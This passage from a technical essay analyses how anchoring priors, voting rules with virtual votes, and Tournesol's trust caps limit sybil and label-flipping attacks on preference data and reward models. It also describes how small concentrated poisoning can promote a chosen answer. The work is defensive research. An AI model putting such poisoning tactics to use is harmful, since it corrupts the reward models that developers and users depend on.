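Without an anchor, the sybils put B narrowly ahead. At λ = 0.1 the honest majority's choice wins again, though by much less than it should, and at λ = 1 most of the damage is gone. The right-hand column shows the effect of a wrong reference when no fake accounts vote. The honest majority's choice still wins at λ = 0.1, but it loses once λ exceeds 0.236.

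The general limit is loose here. At λ = 1 the sybils move the gap by 0.17, while the limit is 0.6, and at λ = 0.1 they move it by 0.63, while the limit is 6. The proof doesn't use the curvature of the loss itself, which greatly reduces the shift when λ is small. It also allows for honest and fake comparisons pulling in opposite directions at full strength at once, which cannot happen on a single pair.

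A simpler rule decides who wins. The left-hand side of the equation rises with θ, so its value at θ = 0 settles the sign of the solution, and A leads exactly when

$$p + \lambda\theta_0 > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A reference that favours B therefore works like a supermajority requirement: to rank above B, A must win a share of the comparisons that exceeds one half by more than λ|θ0|. Some voting rules create a similar effect by openly adding a block of votes for B. At λ = 0.1 A needs 58.5%, and at λ = 0.236 it needs 70%. Above λ = 0.59 even unanimous raters could not reverse the reference's ranking, because A would need more than 100%.

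By the same rule, when the reference correctly favours A, sybils who vote only for B must supply 28.6% of all comparisons to put B ahead at λ = 0. They need 40.7% at λ = 0.1 and 57.1% at λ = 0.236.

Any λ between 0.012 and 0.236 defeats the attack in the first case and preserves the honest majority's preference in the second. This range is wide only because the honest majority is large. If honest raters favoured A by 52 to 48, a wrong reference of the same size would override them at any λ of 0.024 or more. A developer has to set λ before knowing how large the honest majorities will be, and has to use the same λ for every pair.

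The outcome is worse still when the reference is wrong and the sybils agree with it. At λ = 0.2, with the reference at −0.847, A needs to win 67% of the comparisons. Honest raters choose A in 70%, so A wins if nobody interferes. An attacker can reverse that result with just over 4% of the comparisons, compared with 28.6% when there is no anchor. An attacker who knows the reference can look for questions where it favours the attacker's preferred answer and honest raters only narrowly overcome it.

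### Published bounds for comparisons

In the research on Bradley–Terry scores, a method is Lipschitz resilient if each changed comparison moves the result by at most a fixed amount $L$, so that $m$ changes move it by at most $mL$. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) defines the property per voter, so that discarding everything a voter submitted changes each final score by at most $L$. Plain means and medians do not satisfy this second definition. The first definition allows an account that submits fifty comparisons to move the result by up to $50L$, while the second allows it to move each score by at most $L$. Under both, an attacker with more accounts can do more damage.

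Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, proved the comparison version for a wide family of models. In the original Bradley–Terry model a comparison has a winner and a loser. The generalised family also allows graded answers, such as the position of a slider between two videos. The modeller specifies how people would answer if the two options were equally good, and everything else follows. If $r_{ab}$ is the recorded answer for options $a$ and $b$, the scores minimise

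$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_a \theta_a^2 + \sum_{(a,b)}\bigl(\Phi(\theta_a-\theta_b) - r_{ab}(\theta_a-\theta_b)\bigr).$$

The first term is a quadratic penalty with zero as the reference, and it comes from a Gaussian prior on the scores with variance σ². Φ is a convex function that depends on the assumed distribution of answers, and its slope at a given score gap is the expected answer for that gap. So each comparison pulls on the scores in proportion to the difference between the expected and recorded answers.

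Fageot and colleagues show that if no answer can exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, each added, removed or altered comparison moves the list of scores by at most

$$4\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}\,\sigma^2.$$

The proof is the one above, applied to a single comparison. The prior supplies a curvature of $1/\sigma^2$. Changing a comparison alters two entries of the gradient by at most $2r_{\max}$ each, so the gradient changes by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}$ in length. The remaining factor of 2 comes from an unnecessarily weak lemma. The corresponding lemma in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* does not have this factor, so the true limit is at most half the published one. For ordinary wins and losses, recorded as +½ and −½ to match the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the published bound is 2.83σ² and the tighter one is 1.41σ². Centring the prior on a trusted reference instead of zero changes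 neither bound, because the prior's contribution cancels from the difference between the two gradients.

This defence requires bounded answers. If raters may enter any number and the model treats the answers as Gaussian, the fitted scores are a linear function of what they enter. With one comparison, a prior variance of 1 for each score and unit noise, the fitted gap is two-thirds of the number entered. Entering 1,000 gives a gap of 667, and entering a million gives a gap a thousand times larger. A stronger prior lowers the fraction but doesn't cap the gap. Binary choices avoid the problem because a rater can't enter an arbitrarily strong preference. If a developer lets annotators report how much better one answer is, the scale needs a cap.

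Fageot and colleagues also prove that the scores are monotone, meaning that an option's score rises when it does better in any of its comparisons. So an attacker cannot raise a target's score by making it lose, and an honest rater's vote for an option never lowers that option's score.

These guarantees were not designed for sybils. The model estimates scores from one person's comparisons, and the video-recommendation platform Tournesol uses it that way before combining contributors in a separate step. Each pair appears at most once in the data, which caps the total number of comparisons. The outliers that Fageot and colleagues mention are misclicks, which they describe as extremely common online. Misclicks are accidental and don't all favour the same option, so capping the effect of each one helps even when there are many. The cap on the total matters more against an attacker, who can submit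 as many comparisons as the rules allow.

### What the anchor costs when everyone is honest

In one simulation, Fageot and colleagues varied the strength of the prior and measured the error in the recovered scores. They drew true scores for 500 alternatives from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each pair had a 20% chance of being compared, so each alternative appeared in about 100 comparisons, and each comparison gave a graded answer between −1 and 1. They ran the simulation with ten random seeds and measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the squared size of the true scores.

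A weak prior gave slightly lower error than no prior. This suggests that a little anchoring can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it, because it reduces the effect of noise in the comparisons. Fageot and colleagues conjecture that the best prior variance is the variance of the true scores.

The test favoured the anchor, though, because the true scores averaged zero and the prior pulled toward zero, making the reference right on average. The data also came from the model the estimator assumed, which Fageot and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, and the test included no attackers. An experiment like this one would not reveal the harm from a reference that is systematically wrong about some subject. The gain also came from weak priors, whereas a developer worried about sybils would choose a much stronger one.

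*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to data that mixes comparisons with ratings. Its model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score marks the line between good and bad, and learns that score along with the other parameters. SCoRa also lets scores depend on features. Each item $a$ has a list of known features $x_a$, the model learns a list of weights $w$, and the item's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The penalty then applies to the weights.

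SCoRa's bound on the effect of each edit to the data is

$$4\,\sigma_{\max}^2\,\max(R_{\max},T_{\max})\,\max\bigl(1,\textstyle\max_a\|x_a\|\bigr)\,\|x\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the larger of the prior variances for the weights and the rating line, $R_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the largest possible comparison and rating, and $\|x\|$ measures the size of the whole table of features. Without features the last two factors equal 1. The bound for comparisons alone then falls from 5.66$r_{\max}$σ² in the earlier paper to 4$r_{\max}$σ², which is still above the 2.83$r_{\max}$σ² that a careful count allows.

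The factor $\|x\|$ can be large. If 10,000 items have identical features of length 1, it equals 100, because a comparison that involves one of them moves all 10,000 scores together. This helps honest raters, since a few judgements can settle the scores of many similar answers, but it also helps an attacker. This advantage to the attacker is the linear counterpart of the weakness in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, where the data held many near-copies of the target.

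Fageot and colleagues state in the SCoRa paper that a small prior variance improves resilience "at the cost of reduced data fitting". They do not measure how much the fit worsens under attack. Their experiments use only honest simulated raters and mainly test whether a fixed budget is better spent on ratings, comparisons or both.

### A fixed prior fades

The published bounds add up the loss over comparisons, whereas λ is a weight against the average. Dividing the summed loss by $n$ converts one into the other:

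$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}.$$

With a fixed prior variance, the effective anchor strength λ falls as comparisons arrive. For the earlier pair, with 30% sybils, a correct reference and a prior variance of 1 on the gap, λ is 0.1 after 10 comparisons and A leads by 0.21. B leads from the 85th comparison onward, although the sybils' share has not changed. At 1,000 comparisons the anchor makes almost no difference.

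In ordinary statistics, a prior should fill in for missing evidence and lose influence as evidence accumulates. In the SCoRa experiments, which kept the prior fixed, the correlation between estimated and true scores of 100 items approached 1 as the budget grew from 10 to 100,000 queries. But this reasoning assumes that each new comparison adds independent information. Two hundred comparisons from one person's accounts add about as much information as that person's opinion, yet the formula treats them as 200 independent comparisons.

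Each fake comparison adds another $L$ to the total, so the attacker's influence is unlimited unless the number of fake comparisons is capped. With a prior variance of 1, the published bound allows a movement of 2.83 for one fake binary comparison and 28 for ten. A gap of 3 already means that 95% of raters should agree, so a bound of 28 rules out nothing. To limit the movement from 1,000 fake comparisons to 0.2, the prior variance must be about 0.00007. In a set of 10,000 comparisons, that is equivalent to λ = 1.41, the very strong anchor discussed earlier.

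Shrinking the prior variance in proportion to $1/n$ keeps λ fixed, so the anchor no longer weakens as comparisons accumulate. It also removes the guarantee that enough honest evidence will override a wrong reference. In the example with a wrong reference of −0.847 and λ = 1, the gap is −0.52 whether there are a hundred honest comparisons or a hundred million. A developer could compromise by letting the anchor weaken with the number of verified people rather than the number of comparisons. That would again let evidence outweigh the prior as it accumulates, but it requires the identity checks whose absence made the anchor necessary.

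### Small honest groups

The first limit applies to any group that supplies a share $w$ of the comparisons, because its proof doesn't assume that the sybils are dishonest. The group's influence is at most $2wG/\lambda$, whether its members are bots, nurses or speakers of a minority language.

In a table of scores, a penalty strong enough to limit a small attack can also nearly cancel honest judgements. Wu and colleagues needed to reverse only 0.3% of the labels to promote their worst-scoring answer. Preventing any 0.3% of the comparisons from moving the scores by more than 0.2 requires λ = 0.042. An honest pair of answers that accounts for 0.3% of the comparisons has a weight of only 0.003 in the average loss, and the rest of the data gives no information about that pair, so the penalty dominates. If the reference rates the two answers equally and every rater prefers A, the fitted model predicts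 that only about 52% of raters prefer A, up from 50% under the reference.

When one pair makes up all the data, its predicted vote share at the solution differs from the recorded share by λ times its distance from the reference. This is the one-pair case of a more general distortion that Procaccia and colleagues worked out. For a pair that makes up a fraction $w$ of the data, the difference is λ/$w$ times that distance. So the more often a pair is compared, the closer its scores are to the votes rather than the reference. A developer could instead set λ for each pair by its number of comparisons, but then a few sybils could control the scores of pairs that honest raters ignore.

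Perhaps no choice of penalty can avoid this. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that, when each voter scores only some of the options, no Lipschitz-resilient voting rule can always recover a preference that a majority of sufficiently active voters share. They prove that their own rule recovers preferences on which *all* the voters agree, once enough of them have scored each option. They have not proved the conjecture, and it concerns votes given as scores rather than a reward model's comparisons.

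### Linear heads and trained networks

A reward model for a language model scores text it has never seen, which a table cannot do. As Lambert describes, developers usually attach a small linear head to a language model. The head turns the model's final hidden state into one number. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes this reward as $h \cdot w$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the text and $w$ is the head, both vectors with $d$ entries.

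If the developer freezes the language model and trains only the head, both limits carry over. The hidden states are fixed features, the loss is convex in $w$, and the penalty pulls $w$ toward a trusted head $w_0$. Suppose no hidden state is longer than $B$. The gradient of one comparison is then no longer than $2B$, so sybils move the head by at most $4\varepsilon B/\lambda$, and the score of any answer by at most

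$$\frac{4\varepsilon B^2}{\lambda}.$$

This covers every answer the policy might write whose hidden state has norm at most $B$, including answers no rater saw. The KL bound required this guarantee.

The constant can be very large, however. A hidden state with 4,096 entries of typical size 1 has a length of 64, so $B^2$ is 4,096. Limiting sybils who supply 10% of the comparisons to a shift of 0.2 would then require a λ of about 8,200. Rescaling the hidden states to length 1 reduces the required λ to 2 without changing the set of reward functions the head can represent, though it changes the size of the penalty relative to the scores. A reported λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the features.

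Shared features can also make an answer's score fall when it wins a comparison, as *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) shows. If a model's only feature is length, and $a$ has length 1 and $b$ has length 2, a rater who prefers $a$ pushes the weight on length down, which lowers the score of $a$. The score of $b$ falls twice as far, so the gap still moves in favour of $a$, and SCoRa guarantees only that. An attacker could exploit this, for instance by lowering the scores of a whole class of answers through comparisons that one member of the class wins. The paper notes that the problem arises even in linear models, and it gives conditions on the features that prevent it.

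Most developers train the whole network, not just the head, and the proofs don't cover that case. The score is then a nonlinear function of millions or billions of weights, so the loss is no longer convex in them. It can have many minima, and changing a handful of labels can move training from one minimum to a distant one. If the loss never curved downward faster than some known rate μ, a λ larger than μ would restore strong convexity, and the limit would be $2\varepsilon G/(\lambda-\mu)$. Nobody has a useful value of μ or $G$ for a large language model, because the gradient with respect to one layer grows with the weights in the others.

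A cruder argument does survive. If training starts at the reference weights $w_0$ and ends with a penalised loss no higher than where it began, the penalty at the end cannot exceed the average loss $L(w_0)$ at the start. Hence

$$\|w-w_0\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2L(w_0)}{\lambda}},$$

with no need for convexity or a limit on the gradient. A reference that rates all answers equally has an average loss of log 2, which makes the distance at most 1.18/√λ. This limits everyone together, like $G/\lambda$, and contains no ε, so it gives no credit for a small sybil share. It also measures distance between weights. In a deep network a small movement in the weights can produce a large change in the score of some particular answer, and an attacker would look for that answer.

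Other guarantees are similarly limited. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) studied a framework that includes both DPO and generalised Bradley–Terry models. They observed that training on a preference for one response over another can make the preferred response less likely. Under mild assumptions, they proved only a local property of pairs in general, and they list extra conditions for stronger guarantees.

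With the network frozen, the proofs apply again, but the head can express only preferences that the existing features capture. It is less clear whether freezing also helps in practice. Wu and colleagues' linear reward model withstood more reversed labels than their neural one, which suggests that linear models may have an advantage. But neither model had a trusted reference, so the comparison doesn't test the anchor.

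## Voting rules that add votes for the status quo

On a single pair of answers, the quadratic penalty works like requiring a supermajority before the answer the reference ranks lower can win. The voting theorists Ehud Shapiro, Nimrod Talmon, Gal Shahaf and Reshef Meir calculate how large a supermajority must be for a given share of sybils, or fake voters. Their results are for ballots rather than reward models, but they are exact and show when a rule can both stop fake voters and follow honest ones.

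In *Incorporating Reality into Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2018) use the status quo, which they call Reality, as their reference. They object that standard voting theory treats all options alike. In a vote on one proposal, a "no" is a vote for the status quo. With several proposals, voters lose that choice unless the organisers happen to put it on the ballot, so Shapiro and Talmon make it a permanent option. They wanted it mainly as a way out of cycles, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the defence against fake voters came later.

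### Safety and liveness

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) defines two properties of voting rules for communities with fake voters, or sybils. A rule is sybil safe if it replaces the status quo only with an option that a base rule would choose from the honest votes alone. The base rule is the one the community would use if it had no sybils, such as simple majority. A rule has sybil liveness if honest voters can get any alternative elected, however the sybils vote.

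Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that never changes anything is safe. Liveness is a weak requirement, because a rule satisfies it even if honest voters can win only when unanimous.

Giving one option a special status avoids an older impossibility result by Conitzer and Yokoo. As Shahaf and colleagues summarise it, when no option is special, very few rules remove every incentive to create fake voters. Such a rule elects an option that every voter supports and otherwise picks a winner at random. Sybil safety is a weaker requirement, because it still allows fake voters to help pass a proposal that most honest voters want, or to block one.

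### The one-third limit

Take one proposal against the status quo, with everyone voting, and suppose sybils cast a share ε of the votes. If they all vote yes, the proposal has honest majority support only when the total yes share exceeds

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

This is the lowest safe threshold, because the sybils and slightly less than half of the honest voters could together reach any lower one.

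For liveness, suppose the sybils all vote no. The honest voters can supply at most $1-\varepsilon$ of the votes, so they can win only if

$$1-\varepsilon > \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{1}{3}.$$

When sybils make up more than one third of the voters, the rule is still safe, but they can veto any change to the status quo. Shahaf and colleagues point out that one third is also the limit in distributed computing on how many machines can misbehave arbitrarily before the rest fail to agree.

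When the sybil share $\varepsilon$ is below one third, honest voters can still pass a change that all sybils oppose, provided at least $(1+\varepsilon)/(2(1-\varepsilon))$ of honest voters support it. This is 55% when ε is 5%, 61% at 10%, 75% at 20% and 93% at 30%. Liveness is therefore possible in theory at sybil shares well above those at which most communities could reach the required majority.

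The rule also depends on an estimate of ε. Shahaf and colleagues suggest sampling voters at random, checking whether each is genuine, for instance by looking at their Facebook profile, and adding a margin for error. If 20 out of 200 sampled accounts are fake, the estimate is 10%, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 14%. Using that limit raises the threshold from 55% to 57%. But a convincing fake profile would pass the check, so the estimate can be too low. If the threshold is 55% and the true sybil share is 20%, sybils can pass a proposal that only 44% of honest voters support.

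### Virtual votes

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, reach the same threshold by another route. Their "reality-enforcing" rule adds fictitious votes for the status quo and then applies the base rule. Let τ be the number of virtual votes divided by the number of real ones. With a yes share of $y$, the proposal wins by simple majority when

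$$y > (1-y) + \tau, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad y > \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

Setting τ = ε gives the safe threshold, so the right number of virtual votes equals the number of sybils. If the sybils vote yes, the virtual votes cancel them and the honest votes decide. If the sybils vote no, the honest voters can win only if they outnumber the sybils and virtual votes combined, which again gives the one-third limit.

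The formulas also apply when τ is too small for full safety. With 20% sybils, they give the following levels of honest support.

| Virtual votes (τ) | Honest support needed if sybils vote yes | Honest support needed if sybils vote no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 43.75% | 68.75% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |

In each row, the sybils decide the result anywhere between the two figures. This range is 25 percentage points wide in every row, and in general $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ wide, whatever τ is. Virtual votes only move this range to cases where an honest majority already wants the change. At τ = ε, the worst the sybils can do is keep the status quo.

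Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can do better if it uses only the ballots. A live rule must pass some proposal that every sybil opposes, where the yes votes make up at most $1-\varepsilon$ of the total. If the totals were the same but the sybils were among the yes voters, the rule would have the same ballots and pass the proposal again, but honest yes votes would make up at most $1-2\varepsilon$ of the total. When ε is one third or more, that is no more than half of the honest voters, so the rule isn't safe. The 520 votes for A, which may include 200 fakes, pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The theorem doesn't cover systems with other information about accounts, such as identity checks that let them cap the weight of untrusted voters.

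### Honest people who don't vote

Sybils always turn up to vote, and honest people often don't. Write $a$ for the share of the whole population, sybils included, who are honest and abstain, and measure ε against the whole population too. In the worst case every abstainer would have voted no. The rule then needs virtual votes equal in number to the sybils and the abstainers combined. To pass a proposal that the sybils oppose, the active honest voters must outnumber the sybils plus all those virtual votes:

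$$1-\varepsilon-a > \varepsilon + (\varepsilon+a), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 3\varepsilon + 2a < 1.$$

Meir and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the ballots can exceed this limit. They present 20% sybils with 20% abstaining as a workable case, but those figures give a total of exactly 1, which their theorem rules out.

The limit is severe at realistic turnouts. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, no rule can guarantee both properties, even without sybils, because the guarantee requires that fewer than half of eligible people abstain.

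If honest voters are a random sample of the honest population, the abstainers probably agree with them, and the rule needs virtual votes only for the sybils. The limit becomes $3\varepsilon + a < 1$. Dividing by the turnout, $1-a$, shows that sybils must account for less than a third of the votes actually cast. With a finite number of voters, safety then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

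For preference data, adding votes for the reference works better when a developer assigns pairs to raters at random than when the developer relies on feedback buttons. People who choose to press a button may differ from those who don't, and the extra votes are a poor remedy when most people give no feedback.

### Several proposals

Virtual votes work less well when voters each pick one of several options and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose 40% of all voters are honest and want X, slightly under 40% are honest and want Y, and the sybils, slightly over 20%, vote for Y. Y wins with 60%, although more honest voters wanted X. Virtual votes for the status quo don't help X beat Y, and they can stop Y only by outnumbering its votes. That would take so many virtual votes that even unanimous honest voters could never change anything. Meir and colleagues conclude that this version cannot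 be both safe and live once sybils exceed 20%.

Keeping the supermajority requirement solves the problem. An option wins only if it gets more than $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ of all votes; otherwise the status quo stays. With full turnout, the limit is again one third. The drawback is that the status quo can win without any votes.

Shahaf and colleagues take a similar approach to ranked ballots. They first discard any option that fails to beat the status quo by the required supermajority. A remaining option wins if it beats every other remaining option by the same supermajority, and if none does, the status quo stays. They also give a practical procedure, based on one Ramon Llull proposed in 1299. It compares the options in turn, then checks the final winner against any it hasn't yet faced.

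The one-third limit still holds for separate yes/no questions when each has enough virtual votes. Without virtual votes, a coordinated group can win every question. In an example from Meir and colleagues, 60 honest voters split into three groups of 20, and each group supports one of three measures and opposes the other two. There are also 21 sybils, who support all three. Every measure passes by 41 votes to 40, although two-thirds of the honest voters opposed it.

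### Choosing a number

Some votes set a quantity, such as an interest rate or a fee. If each voter names a value and prefers results closer to it, the usual choice is the median. One extreme vote can't move the median far, but many fake votes can still shift it, and nobody can tell from the ballots whether the fakes pushed it up or down. Shahaf and colleagues therefore consider only updates to an existing value. If the median is above the current value, their rule removes the highest ε share of votes and takes the median again. If the new median is still above the current value, it becomes the result. Otherwise, the current value stays. Downward moves work the same way in reverse.

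Suppose the current value is 0. Eighty honest voters each name a different whole number from 1 to 80, and 20 sybils name 1,000. The ordinary median is about 50. Removing the top 20 votes lowers it to about 40, the median of the honest votes alone. If the sybils all name 0 instead, the rule removes the 20 highest honest votes and returns about 20. So the sybils cannot push the value beyond what the honest voters want, but they can halve the change from the current value.

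Meir and colleagues show that this rule gives the same result as adding virtual votes at the current value and taking the median of all votes, real and virtual. With full turnout it has the same one-third limit, and Shahaf and colleagues argue that no safe rule can move the value further. Abstention matters much less if each absent voter's ballot goes to the active voter with the nearest opinion. The one-third limit then holds with high probability even when few honest people vote, if those few are a random sample. Meir and colleagues describe this form of delegation as a strong assumption.

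A reward score is also a number, but annotators usually compare answers instead of scoring them, and a reward model produces many scores that depend on one another. Shahaf and colleagues leave voting on several quantities at once to future work.

### Virtual comparisons

A developer can protect a reward model in the same way by adding comparisons instead of votes. The results below follow from the Bradley–Terry model for one pair of answers, not from the voting papers or from any experiment.

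Suppose a share $p$ of the real comparisons favours A, and the reference predicts a share $p_0$. For every real comparison, the developer adds τ virtual ones, of which a share $p_0$ favours A. Unpenalised training then reproduces the combined share,

$$\frac{p+\tau p_0}{1+\tau}.$$

With the same τ, sybils can change this share by at most $\varepsilon/(1+\tau)$, and all raters together can move it at most $1/(1+\tau)$ from the reference. As τ grows, both limits shrink at the same rate, as they do under the quadratic penalty.

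The table shows the fitted share for A when honest raters favour A by 70 to 30 and sybils always choose B.

| τ | 30% sybils, reference 70% for A | 40% sybils, reference 70% for A | No sybils, reference 30% for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 43% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 56% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 64% | 38% |

To keep A ahead, τ must exceed 0.05 against 30% sybils and 0.4 against 40%. If the reference wrongly favours B, its votes overturn the honest majority once τ exceeds 1. The 40% case is consistent with the one-third limit because the honest majority here wants what the reference favours. If the reference favoured B, 40% sybils could block A under any τ large enough to be safe, even if every honest rater preferred A.

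These values of τ are small because the honest majority is large. A guarantee that holds for any honest majority, however narrow, needs more. Virtual votes all support the status quo, whereas virtual comparisons split 70 to 30 partly cancel, and only the difference of 40 points protects A. Full safety requires this difference to match the sybil share:

$$\tau\,(2p_0 - 1) \ge \varepsilon.$$

If 10% of annotators are sybils, τ must be 0.25 when the reference prefers one answer 70% to 30%, but 1 when it prefers it 55% to 45%. A reference that rates the answers equally can't protect the ranking at any τ. An attacker would therefore benefit from targeting pairs on which the reference is nearly neutral.

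ε in these formulas is the sybil share on one pair, not in the whole dataset. An attack as concentrated as the one by Wu and colleagues could exceed a third of the comparisons that matter for one answer while remaining a tiny share of the total. And like a fixed prior, a fixed number of virtual comparisons loses influence as real ones arrive.

A developer can use virtual comparisons with a neural reward model by adding them to the training data, without changing the loss. But the one-pair guarantees don't extend to a network, and the voting theorems don't cover even a table of scores for many answers. Fitting such a table without a penalty resembles the Borda count, which Shahaf and colleagues list among the base rules still to study.

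### The advantage of whatever exists

All these rules favour the status quo, whether or not it deserves the advantage. A rule that allows for 10% sybils rejects a proposal with 54% support even if every voter is genuine. Shapiro and Talmon acknowledge that their most conservative rule for ranked ballots can keep the status quo even when every voter ranks it last, if the alternatives form a cycle. The definition of safety also favours the status quo, since it counts keeping it as safe even when an honest majority wants to abandon it.

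Proponents defend these rules partly by arguing that the status quo's advantage is modest. When sybils make up less than 10% of voters, a change needs the support of less than 61.2% of honest voters, which Shahaf and colleagues call "quite reasonable". Any smaller advantage would let sybils force changes. When majority preferences form a cycle, Shapiro and Talmon describe keeping the status quo as "a safe, albeit conservative, bet", and they offer more permissive rules that elect one of the alternatives. They also stress that each successful proposal becomes the new status quo, so a community can draft, vote and revise until it reaches something that most people prefer.

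The point about size is persuasive when the sybil share really is small. Repeated votes help when people keep finding better proposals, but they don't help a majority that is too small to win, so the proposal with 54% support would fail every time. In the earlier vote on a number, sybils who name 0 could hold the value at about 20 indefinitely. If a harmful change passes because someone underestimated the sybil share, it becomes the new status quo, and honest voters then need a supermajority to undo it.

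The case for favouring the status quo is weaker still for reward models. Shapiro and Talmon cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that the status quo has a built-in advantage, but Arrow was thinking more of legislation than of choosing candidates. Two answers to a prompt are more like candidates. Neither is the status quo, so the developer has to decide which one the reference should favour.

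Updating the reference also removes the protection that the status quo has in a vote. Suppose a developer uses each round's fitted share as the next round's reference. With 30% sybils, τ = 1 and a first reference of 70% for A, the share for A falls to 59.5%, then 54.3%, 51.6%, 50.3% and 49.7%, so B leads after five rounds. The supermajority rule would keep A in every round, because sybils who fall short of the threshold in one round gain no advantage in the next.

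## Tournesol's capped voting rights and regularised median

The one-third limit applies to voting rules that use only the ballots. A platform that also has information about its accounts can restrict the voting weight of fake ones. One example is Tournesol, a non-profit project whose volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones more people should see. Its software, Solidago, turns the comparisons into a score for each video. The project's documentation page *Pipeline* lists the steps and their default settings.

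Solidago pulls scores toward an anchor of zero twice, first for each contributor's own scores and later for each video's combined score. The second pull provides nearly all the protection against sybils, but only because the software first limits the weight of untrusted accounts. To see how these steps fit together, suppose someone opens an account and moves a slider to record that video A is much better than video B.

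### From an email address to trust

The weight of that comparison depends first on the contributor's email address. Tournesol gives starting trust to people with a verified address on a domain where one person cannot easily obtain many addresses. An employer's domain might qualify, but a free webmail service would not. Their starting trust is 0.8 by default, compared with 1 in the published formula, and everyone else starts at 0.

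Contributors can pass trust on by vouching for one another. An algorithm called LipschiTrust computes each user's trust as

$$t_u = \min\Bigl(1,\; p_u + \beta \sum_v s_{vu}\, t_v\Bigr),$$

where $p_u$ is the starting trust, $s_{vu}$ is the share of user $v$'s vouches that goes to $u$, and β is 0.8. No user's trust can exceed 1, and each step along a chain of vouches loses at least a fifth of the trust.

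This loss limits the damage from a careless or dishonest voucher. Suppose Alice has trust $t$, and let $D$ be the total trust that other users and Alice herself would lose if she withdrew all her vouches. Her vouches directly supply at most $\beta t$. The people who lose trust then have less to pass on, which costs the network at most another $\beta D$. So $D \le \beta t + \beta D$, and therefore

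$$D \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,t.$$

At β = 0.8 the factor is 4, so if Alice is fully trusted and vouches only for fake accounts, she adds at most 4 units of trust to the system, however many accounts she vouches for.

The same sum bounds the trust an attacker can gain from one trusted address. If the attacker starts with a single trust of 0.8 and all the fake accounts vouch for one another, their total trust cannot exceed 0.8/(1 − 0.8), which is again 4. Getting close to that limit takes many accounts, because every user also makes an implicit vouch of weight 5 for a "sink" that discards the trust it receives. A hundred such accounts reach a total of about 3.4, and a thousand reach 3.9.

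The sink also slows honest newcomers. If a fully trusted friend vouches for only one person, five-sixths of the friend's vouching goes to the sink, and the newcomer receives a trust of only 0.13. The newcomer would need eight such friends to reach full trust.

### A cap on the weight of untrusted accounts

A rule that counted only trusted contributors would be secure, but it would exclude most people who sign up. Tournesol instead tops up the votes of less trusted contributors until the total top-up reaches a cap. For each video, let $T$ be the sum of the trust of everyone who has scored it. Each contributor gets a voting weight equal to their trust or to a common minimum level, whichever is larger. The software sets that minimum as high as possible, up to 1, subject to

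$$\text{total excess over trust} \;\le\; 2 + 0.1\,T.$$

Suppose twenty fully trusted people have scored a video, so the trusted weight is 20 and the cap is 4. Four accounts with no trust would each get a full vote, four hundred would each get a hundredth of a vote, and forty thousand would each get a ten-thousandth. In every case, the untrusted accounts together have 4 votes, or a sixth of the total weight.

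That share depends on $T$. With no trusted voters, the untrusted accounts have all the weight, though never more than 2 votes in total. Their share is a third when $T$ is 5 and falls toward 9.1% as $T$ grows. The cap therefore keeps sybils without trusted addresses below the one-third limit on any video that more than five fully trusted people have scored, without anyone having to estimate the number of sybils.

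Tournesol sets the cap separately for each video, based only on the trusted weight behind that video. An attacker who sends every fake account to one video therefore gains nothing from the thousands of videos those accounts ignore. This matters because the attacks on reward models succeeded by concentrating a tiny share of the data on one target.

The cap treats honest newcomers and fake accounts alike if they have no trust. Ten such newcomers would share the 4 votes and get 0.4 of a vote each. If 390 fake accounts then arrive, each account without trust gets 0.01 of a vote, and the newcomers' combined weight falls from 4 votes to 0.1. An attacker can take away nearly all of newcomers' influence while holding far less voting weight than the trusted contributors. Anyone whose employer or university is missing from the list of domains is exposed to this.

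### One contributor's own scores

Solidago next converts the slider position into scores for A and B. It fits a generalised Bradley–Terry model to one person's comparisons at a time, with a Gaussian prior that pulls the scores toward zero. The prior is deliberately weak. If its weight is 0.02, which corresponds to a variance of 50, and answers range from −1 to 1, the published bound on the effect of one comparison is

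$$4\sqrt{2} \times 1 \times 50 \approx 283.$$

The default standard deviation of 7 gives a variance of 49 and a bound of 277. A careful proof can halve the bound to about 140. Later steps rescale the scores so that most have a size of about 1. A limit of 140 therefore doesn't prevent anything an attacker might want to do.

A comparison's actual effect is smaller than the bound but still large. If the contributor's only comparison puts the slider all the way toward A, solving the model's equation with the default prior gives a gap of about 9.9 between the two videos' scores. A single comparison can thus produce personal scores that imply a very confident preference, which would be dangerous if the platform averaged them.

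The weak prior is reasonable here because it lets each person's scores closely follow what that person says, while the steps that combine scores across people provide the security. Each fit also uses only one contributor's data, so however much a fake account distorts its own scores, it cannot directly change anyone else's.

### The regularised median

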